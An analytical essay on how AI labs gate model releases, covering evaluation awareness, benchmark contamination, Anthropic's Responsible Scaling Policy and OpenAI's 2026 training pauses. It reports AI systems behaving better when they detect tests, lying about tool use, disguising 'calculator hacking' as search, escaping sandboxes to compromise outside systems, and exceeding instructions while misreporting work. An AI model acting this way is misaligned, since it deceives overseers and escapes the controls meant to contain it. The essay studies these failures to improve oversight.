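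Suppose that expert testers sense a problem with half of the sycophantic updates and a fifth of the others. If they have doubts about an update that passed the A/B test, the chance that it is sycophantic rises to 29%. OpenAI should then hold the update if releasing a sycophantic one does more than about two and a half times as much harm as delaying a good one. So a vague warning can be worth acting on even when it is usually a false alarm. But OpenAI has not said how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine, so outsiders cannot work out how much weight this warning deserved.

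OpenAI announced several changes to its release decisions:

- Problems with behaviour, including deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality, can now block a release. OpenAI committed to acting on indirect measurements or testers' judgement even when A/B results look good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Some updates will first go to volunteers who want to give feedback.
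- Hands-on testing will count for more, and OpenAI will improve its offline and A/B tests.
- The company will announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

The first change matters most because OpenAI had previously used its tests for deception and hallucination mainly to track progress. But the company did not say how serious a tester's concern must be to stop a release, or who decides. The April 2025 update had no large trial of its behaviour before release, and the volunteer stage would give OpenAI another chance to catch a problem before it reached every user.

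### Models that recognise tests

Adding a sycophancy test helps only if a model behaves in the test as it does with users. A model that recognises the test may behave better than usual, which would lower the test's predictive validity.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts from tests from 333 transcripts from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best.

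The ability seems to have a basis in the models' internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could use this activity to tell test prompts from real ones in each of six models, scoring above 0.7 on the same scale.

Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they notice one unprompted and act on it. But there is some evidence that awareness of being tested affects behaviour. They cite experiments in which researchers altered a model's internal signals of being tested and its safety-related behaviour changed. OpenAI also acknowledges that this awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. However, the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute,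 found that a preview of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes suspected it was being tested but was rarely certain.

The effect on a gate could be large. Williams and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify its own conversations. It labelled 99% to 100% of those from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those with real users. Suppose a model lies in one in 100 conversations that it classifies as real, and never in those it classifies as tests. If it correctly classifies 99% of test conversations, a lab that runs 1,000 of them has a 90% chance of seeing no lies. If it correctly classifies only 5%, the lab should see nine or ten.

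Li and colleagues recommend publishing each safety test's results with a measure of how easily a model can recognise that it is being tested. Anyone making a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, would then have to address the possibility that the model behaved well because it recognised the test.

### Tests that differ from the product

A test can also mislead even if the model doesn't detect that it is being tested, because the lab tests something different from what people use. Researchers usually test models through an API, the connection that programmers use, while most people use a chat interface with its own hidden instructions and settings. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts from nine benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) through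 both routes to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average. The two rankings of the seven systems had an average correlation of only 0.52, ranging from 0.11 on a benchmark where all the systems scored about the same to 0.96 on one where their scores differed widely.

Some of the largest gaps between the API and the chat interface were in sycophancy. The researchers took posts from people asking whether they had behaved badly, wrote a version of each with the moral roles reversed, and counted how often a system sided with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better through the API than in the chat interface. A lab that tested only through the API would have seen much less of the problem than its users did. Wang and colleagues could not confirm that the API and the chat interface ran the same version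 of each model, so some of the gaps may come from differences between versions. Copying publicly circulated versions of the chat interface's hidden instructions into the API did not close the accuracy gap.

The prompts may be unrepresentative too. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared the wording and meaning of prompts in two public safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmarks covered a narrow range of hostile requests that did not represent ordinary use. Those requests may still resemble real attacks, but passing the benchmarks is weak evidence of how a model treats someone who wants advice about a quarrel.

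### Benchmarks whose answers leak

A model's training text sometimes includes the questions and answers of the benchmarks used to test it. A high score may then show only that the model remembers the answers. In one experiment in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers added six benchmarks, repeated three times, to a small model's training data. Its average score rose from 42.5% to 53.3%.

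*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four published models for leaked benchmark questions. It gave each model a few solved examples and a new question, then let the model keep writing after it had answered. It counted other questions from the same benchmark as leaked if the model went on to write them out word for word with the official answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of one set of programming problems and 85% of one set of science questions.

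The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong.

| Model | Original average | With leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 78.0 | 76.5 |

The top model drops to last place. The adjustment is harsh, because a model might have solved some leaked questions anyway, but it can also miss leaks that the model did not write out.

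Another way to look for the problem is to change familiar tasks. On 89 programming tasks with altered requirements or starting code, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop could be because the altered tasks were harder. But on a separate benchmark, Kimi-K3.1-Pro's output included what appeared to be hidden marking rules, which it had never been given, in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with one for its predecessor.

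Leaks seem to matter more on hard tasks. *BenchChecker* (2026) removed contaminated cases from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of bug fixing. The ten leading entries each lost more than 20% of their score on bugs that take one to four hours to fix, but less than 10% on quicker ones. On a harder benchmark, one entry's overall score fell by 55.9%.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). The company tracks progress in coding as part of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. Leading models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro has also climbed, from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI later audited that benchmark for flaws too.

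Leaked test answers can cause either kind of error at a safety gate. A model that has seen the answers to a test of dangerous knowledge may look more capable than it is, and the lab may restrict it unnecessarily. If a model has learned the approved answers to a test of good behaviour, the lab may release it when it shouldn't.

Keeping the final test secret helps, but the public scores may then be a poor guide to the result. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging tests by how well they predict later results, known as predictive validity, and cites a contest with 149 teams. Among the 20 teams compared on planning tasks, public and hidden rankings had a correlation of 0.69. Among the 13 compared on carrying out tasks, the correlation was −0.13, but with so few teams the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5.

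### Tests built from real conversations

Some tests do predict behaviour after release. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took conversations that users had with the previous model, removed its last reply and had the new model write another. AI graders counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies, and the researchers repeated the count on real conversations after release. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, and almost the same share of real ones.

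The simulation correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in seven. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) also reports that half of the simulation's forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual rate.

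The correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. Assuming that nothing will change therefore also gives a high correlation. In the study's figures for GPT-5.4, the correlation is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the previous model's rates. In the researchers' own test, the simulation was also no better overall than assuming no change.

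A lab deciding whether to release an update needs to know what will change. For GPT-5.4, the correlation between forecast and actual changes is about 0.4, or 0.7 without one very bad forecast. That forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The table shows that forecast and four others, in cases per 100,000 replies.

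| Misbehaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted a threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly. But it forecast slight falls in emotional reliance and the reinforcement of delusions, the two categories closest to the GPT-4o problem, and both rose. The method might still have caught the GPT-4o update, whose change was big enough for staff to notice within days, but only if someone had told the graders to look for sycophancy or a broader search had found it. Such a search of simulated conversations for GPT-5.1 did find calculator hacking, which had first appeared with that model,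 but the researchers ran it after the release, when they already knew about the behavior.

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product. When Williams and colleagues removed those differences from the calculation, the worst error fell from a factor of 21 to about 2.5. Better engineering could therefore improve the forecasts considerably.

Outsiders can use a weaker version of the method. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024 with five OpenAI models. The rates of misbehaviour in these replays correlated with those in real use at 0.65. Within each kind of misbehaviour, the models' predicted rankings correlated with their real rankings at 0.57 on average. The forecasts' average error was about 37 times as large for misbehaviour tied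 to long tasks with tools, probably because the old conversations contain few such tasks.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from several companies, and their ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the one from Petri, Anthropic's set of invented high-stakes scenarios. The correlation is encouraging for invented tests, but it doesn't show whether either ranking matches behaviour after release. Both rankings may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as making things up, rather than the rare and serious ones Petri is designed to find.

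According to OpenAI, replaying conversations can't measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million messages has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, but it would happen about 100 times a day in a product that handles a billion messages a day.

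## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Replaying ordinary conversations can't show whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, because almost nobody asks for that help. In September 2023 Anthropic published a gate for dangers of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and has revised it eight times since.

### The original rule

The policy began as a set of if-then commitments, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its account of the third version. If a model reached a capability threshold, a set level of dangerous ability, the company had to have stricter safeguards ready. Otherwise, it had to stop training or release until they were. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained the promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable.

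Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 added stronger defences against misuse and theft. The company left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined because it could not yet tell what safeguards more capable models would need. It hoped its staff would finish safeguards sooner if a launch depended on them, and that competitors would copy the policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months.

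The first version also set how and when to test. After a year, the company reviewed its compliance and found several lapses, which Anthropic (2026) lists. One round of tests finished three days late. Some tests left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it make several attempts. In one area, the tests did not include the required safety margin, which was meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had created much risk. The missing margin is the most interesting lapse because the rule required a prediction that the company did not know how to make with any confidence.

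In October 2024, version 2.0 dropped the fixed tests and required Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. A model with unclear results would therefore no longer pass by default.

### Stricter safeguards without proof

In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time, for Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but it considered that uncertainty a reason to act.

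The company has since explained why such doubts are hard to resolve. Its models pass most of the biology tests that are quick and easy to run, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low. But those tests don't show that a novice using one of the models could make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

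Adding safeguards without proof that they are needed makes sense if the burden is small compared with the harm they could prevent. If, for example, leaving out necessary safeguards does 20 times as much harm as adding unnecessary ones, the company should add them whenever the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is above about 5%. The burden of ASL-3 was small enough to justify acting without proof. ASL-3 consisted largely of classifiers, which are smaller models that block dangerous requests and answers, together with access controls and better security. Anthropic says the burden on its operations was reasonable.

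Anthropic also made ASL-3 slightly easier to meet that month. Version 2.2 no longer required the security standard to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting around the classifiers, and that few employees could steal a model. That is reasonable, but AstraZeneca's committee approves a trial's standard before anyone sees the results. A company that changes its standard in the month it first has to meet it will find it harder to persuade outsiders that the deadline didn't prompt the change.

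By February 2026 Anthropic faced the same uncertainty about a second threshold, for models that could automate AI research. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was getting harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, and two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

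### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Version 3.0 dropped the promise to stop regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic gave three main reasons. The thresholds had proved ambiguous, so reaching one did not produce the agreement about danger that the company had hoped would persuade governments to act. Governments had also moved slowly. And the safeguards for the next levels might be impossible for one company to build. RAND, an American research institute, defines five security levels for AI models and describes the highest, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

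Anthropic could have solved the last problem by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it was sure to comply. It says it did not because that would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argued that the old commitments distorted the company's priorities. In one small example, the policy's first version required a full round of tests every three months. Anthropic found that teams were testing often at the expense of testing thoroughly, so it extended the interval to six months. A drug company with a yearly target for candidates has a similar problem, although Anthropic's target was for safety work.

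The argument about acting alone matters most because it means development no longer stops automatically. Anthropic says that if one careful developer pauses while the others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It says this has not yet happened.

Whether the argument works depends on how much a careful lab changes its competitors' behavior. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic's models add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe and five competitors add three points each. If Anthropic stops, its one point disappears. But if its absence makes the competitors more dangerous by an average of more than 0.2 points each, the total goes up. Competition from Anthropic could equally be making each of the others hurry enough to add 0.2 points, in which case stopping would remove two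 points instead of one. Both effects are probably real, but nobody has measured either.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts part of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company adopts good practices and competition for staff and customers pushes others to follow, but he concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks this trade-off is not worth it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic draws its competitors into two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety practices, and that even its best practices are "woefully inadequate". He also points out that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei admits this but thinks it works less well.

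GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, gave the rewritten policy a mixed review, and there are reasons for one. Anthropic no longer promises something it might be unable to do, and it must now publish far more about its reasoning. But the old rule was valuable because it did not depend on the company judging, under commercial pressure, whether stopping would do any good.

### What Anthropic will do alone

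Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, lists four thresholds. For each, it separates what Anthropic plans to do from what Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| A model significantly helps people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
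| A model replaces the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply similar protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | Make the same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security near RAND's fourth level |
| Developers rely heavily on AI systems that could carry out sabotage | Report on the systems' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Make a strong argument that the systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
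| AI automates AI research or dramatically accelerates it | Log and analyse all critical development work, research stronger security, test alignment and publish the findings | Make a strong argument that the models are safe even against leading states and the developer's own staff, and lack dangerous goals |

The "strong argument" in the last column is a safety case. Anthropic prefers it to a fixed list of controls, which it found too rigid for models that don't exist yet. The company acknowledges that developers may disagree about what makes an argument strong, and recommends that independent bodies or governments decide.

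Anthropic also has to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap with dated goals. These are not binding, but the company grades itself on them in public and says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't reach it. Some goals were easy to meet. One only required Anthropic to launch a set of ambitious security projects, which it did within weeks. A more demanding goal, described in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), was to build an internal system that found ways around its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays people for finding flaws. Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027, said it was moderately confident of meeting it, and reported success in October 2026. This kind of goal is more useful because it compares a result with something outside the team's control, while a goal of launching projects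 is closer to a drug company's target for the number of molecules.

### Risk Reports and outside reviewers

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than those it has already reported on. In each report, Anthropic has to describe the dangers, the evidence and the safeguards, and explain why it believes the benefits justify the remaining risk.

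Anthropic doesn't have to publish a Risk Report before releasing a model. But if the model is significantly more capable than those already analysed, Anthropic has to publish a separate analysis. For a comparable internal model, it has 30 days to publish the analysis after deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks, so staff may have been using the model for weeks by then.

Outside review can come even later. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to its board, and asks for public comments within 30 days. It hopes that reviewers will eventually finish before the board sees the report. Reviewers must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the company. A full review is required only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the threshold for automated research, and Anthropic has removed important information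 from the public version. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission, can also ask for one.

### Decisions that can still end in a no

No test result now stops a model automatically. The policy leaves four kinds of decision that can.

| Decision | Who decides | When the answer has to be no |
|---|---|---|
| Is the risk assessment adequate, and should development or release continue? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy | When they judge that it should not |
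| Should Anthropic go ahead largely because other companies' models pose risks anyway? | The same two people, plus the board and the Trust | When any of them withholds approval |
| Should work on a highly capable model continue? | The company | When it has a clear lead, or all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures, and its own case is not yet good enough |
| Should Anthropic pause for some other reason? | The company | Never, but it may choose to |

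The third row is the closest remaining rule to the original, and it applies only when Anthropic has strong evidence about its competitors. Under it, a company in a close race with careless competitors would not have to delay. The fourth row dates from version 3.1, in which Anthropic clarified that it could pause even where the policy did not require it.

Of the five parts of a usable gate, the new policy has clear questions, relevant evidence and named decision-makers. Its thresholds trigger plans and reports rather than a stop, and it has no fixed rule for unclear evidence. In May 2025 uncertainty was enough to activate safeguards, but now the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must decide what it means in each case.

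### Claude Mythos Preview: a restricted release

Anthropic's most visible decision of 2026 was a partial release, between go and no-go. It gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, a skill that helps both people who repair programs and people who attack them. The aim was to let these organisations find and fix flaws before models with similar skills became common.

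AstraZeneca's middle outcome, "consider", means that a trial has not shown whether the drug is good enough. Mythos Preview's ability, by contrast, was clear, but whether that ability did good or harm depended on the user. The lab could address this by choosing the users, but not by testing the model further. A restricted release also gives the lab evidence from real work while it can still withdraw the model from a known group of people.

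Limiting access to approved organisations does not address dangers from internal use, since the lab's own staff keep their access, and it would not stop someone who stole the model from using it. The protection also lasts only until competitors build something similar, so its value depends on how quickly the approved organisations repair their software.

None of the four thresholds in the RSP concerns cyberattacks, so Anthropic was using its own discretion in the best example of it holding back a finished model. This supports the company's claim that it will sometimes act without being forced to, but it also means that nothing in the policy would have prevented a general release.

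### The August Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that misalignment was unlikely to lead to a catastrophe. It based this on eight main claims. The first is that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly. Another is that severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed, which is supported by four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, an examination of the training the company actually used, and direct tests of alignment. Anthropic describes each line of evidence as making hidden misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

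Four moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion if they are independent. If the chance of hidden misalignment starts at 10% and each piece halves the odds, the chance falls to 0.7%. If all four share a blind spot and so count as only one piece, it falls only to about 5%. That could happen if the models behave well whenever researchers are observing them, and Anthropic lists the models' awareness of tests among the report's limitations.

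The claim about covert abilities is uncertain too. Anthropic acknowledges that its models might have stronger covert abilities than it believes, and that the relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.

Any safety case that relies on a model's limited abilities will eventually stop holding. A model that can't carry out sabotage is safe whatever its goals are, but each new model is more likely to have that ability. In its policy, Anthropic allows early safety cases to rely heavily on what models cannot do, but expects later ones to rely on monitoring, restrictions and evidence about how models tend to behave.

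### A threshold that Anthropic says it has met

Anthropic has found the threshold for automated AI research especially hard to define. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set the threshold at the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers could take this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so version 3.1 specified that it meant doubling the overall rate at which capabilities improve. If normal progress is equivalent to making a model nine times larger each year, progress at the threshold is equivalent to making it 81 times larger each year (9 × 9).

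Version 3.4 narrowed the definition again. The threshold is now met if AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubled rate of progress that is plausibly due to automation and likely to accelerate further. Steady progress doesn't count, however much of it comes from AI. Suppose human researchers used to deliver the ninefold yearly improvement, but now deliver only threefold while AI supplies another threefold. The total is still ninefold, so the threshold is not met, although progress would be far slower without AI. Anthropic's reason is that such a trend might simply continue, and the threshold is meant to detect the start of a runaway acceleration.

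METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the August report's section on automated research, using a private version of the report and other non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months after the date it assessed.

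Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress rather than on current models. A day before the filing, Anthropic had written that its new Claude Mythos 5.2 had probably not met the threshold. The statements are compatible because one is about a model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Acting on a forecast leaves more time to prepare. But the rules for highly capable models apply to models that have crossed the threshold, and by its own assessment, Anthropic may not have such a model yet.

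Anthropic announced that this threshold had been met four months after narrowing it, which is evidence against the suspicion that it keeps revising its thresholds to avoid reaching them. Meeting the threshold under the original rule would have raised the question of whether training had to stop, but version 3.4 left the company to decide whether to stop.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the decision, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Eadicicco's *Anthropic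 is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

A hold before pretraining costs least because the company has not yet spent the computing budget, and there is no model yet to steal or misuse. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, a standard that only Anthropic can apply.

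The company will also try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, for significantly more powerful models. Two weeks should be enough to notice a fault as common as GPT-4o's flattery, which OpenAI's staff spotted within days, but it is much too short for the kind of laboratory study that left Anthropic uncertain about biological weapons.

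## OpenAI's training pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 before Anthropic's November delay. Both pauses came after OpenAI's models reached outside systems that the company had meant to keep them away from, whereas Anthropic's delay did not follow an incident. Between the two pauses, OpenAI decided that a new model, Astra, had crossed the highest danger threshold in its safety policy.

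### High and Critical models

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each of three dangerous abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and speeding up AI research. It applies only to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It therefore does not cover a fault like GPT-4o's flattery.

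| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| General meaning | Significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm | Creates a new kind of risk with no ready precedent |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
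| AI research | Helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Fully automates research, for example by delivering a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
| Safeguards needed | Before release, with security controls during development | During development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release |

OpenAI can finish training a model rated High and then hold it until the safeguards are ready. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework does not include that standard. Its examples of safeguards are all for High models, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical.

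Models first go through automated tests, each with a preset score that counts as a warning. OpenAI treats the results as a lower limit on a model's abilities, because someone may later find a better way to draw them out. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results, can ask for deeper study and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the group's members, makes the final decision and can act without the group. The board can reverse the decision.

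OpenAI also reserved the right to lower its requirements if another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the change, judge that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and remain more protective than the other company.

### July and August

According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company's models escaped their isolated environment during internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026 and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The table lists the main decisions that followed.

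| Date | Decision | Trigger | Needed to go on | Written down beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | Stop research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Hugging Face incident | New controls, checked for each type of work | No |
| July or early August | Pause reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, for two weeks | Mainly the same incident | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | No |
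| 7 August | Pause work on Astra that fell short of new security controls | Tests could not rule out Critical cyber ability | Compliance with the new controls | The pause, but not the controls |
| By 18 August | Hold the largest planned reinforcement learning run | The incident and the finding on Astra | Evidence from smaller runs and new security requirements | Only in general terms |
| 1 September | Designate Astra as Critical and plan a restricted release | Further tests | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Yes, but without a number |
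| About 20 September | Pause training, testing and tool use for the latest models, for 11 days | An agent in training reached the internet | Offline training environments | No |
| 28 September | Cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model exceeded its instructions and misreported its work | No published condition | Partly |

In its posts about the August decisions and the Critical designation, OpenAI does not name the people who made them. Under the framework, the final decision belonged to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he had designated.

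Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Fortune also notes that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing once a model became Critical.

The dates suggest that the Hugging Face incident mattered more to the two-week pause than OpenAI's first conclusion about Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the pause in the past tense. If the pause was over by then, it must have begun by 4 August, but OpenAI did not reach that conclusion until the night of 6 August. The company later wrote that it had paused after the Hugging Face incident to strengthen its training systems.

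The response to Astra's test results was much closer to a planned gate. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability. It made the announcement a day after reaching that conclusion, without waiting for proof. It also began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent and paused any activity that did not meet the stricter controls.

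OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra, and it is unclear whether the framework required it to. The framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has *specified* adequate safeguards, so a company that writes its new rules quickly may hardly have to stop. Another passage requires the safeguards to be good enough during development, which fits OpenAI's decision to let only compliant work continue. But without a published Critical standard, outsiders had nothing to compare the new controls with.

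OpenAI kept its largest run paused for longer, until smaller runs had produced more evidence about the models' behaviour and the safeguards. A drug company does something similar when it runs a small trial before paying for Phase III. The approach works less well if a larger run produces abilities or behaviour that the smaller ones did not. OpenAI restarted the run, which was for future versions of Astra, on 28 August after introducing new safety and security requirements. It has not said what result would have kept it paused.

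### The cost of monitoring

Before July, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning, and it did not monitor every run that used tools. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more expensive automated investigators.

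OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the inference it covers (inference means running a model, as opposed to adjusting it). If inference made up half of a training run's computing, monitoring would add about 10% to the total. The company also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the security work but gave no figure.

For the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to show that nothing is wrong. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company now has a rule for unclear evidence, which it lacked when its testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update. A team may lose some training time to a false alarm, but it can no longer continue just because nobody has proved there is a problem.

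### The first Critical model

By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to designate Astra as Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark of known security flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, the company built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it found and exploited unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system.

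OpenAI took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to a firm finding, while Anthropic's long laboratory trial on biological weapons ended in ambiguity. The difference probably has more to do with the kind of danger being tested than with the companies. A company can safely test a model's cyberattack on a computer it controls, but it can't ask a novice to build a biological weapon.

In the same announcement, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. The evidence for the safeguards is harder to assess than the evidence for the danger. On a set of prompts designed to get around its training, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for prohibited help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of producing at least one success. OpenAI therefore also uses classifiers and monitors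 users and accounts.

Another test recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI did not give the number of runs. If there were 100, a model that attacked 3% of the time would still have about a one in 20 chance of never attacking during the test. Astra may also have recognised the test, and a test modelled on one incident is weak evidence of how a model would behave in different ones.

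OpenAI planned to offer Astra widely but give only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cyber abilities, and later extend that access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Anthropic had restricted access to the whole of Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI's approach lets more people benefit from the model, but it relies more on the safeguards that keep ordinary users from using those abilities.

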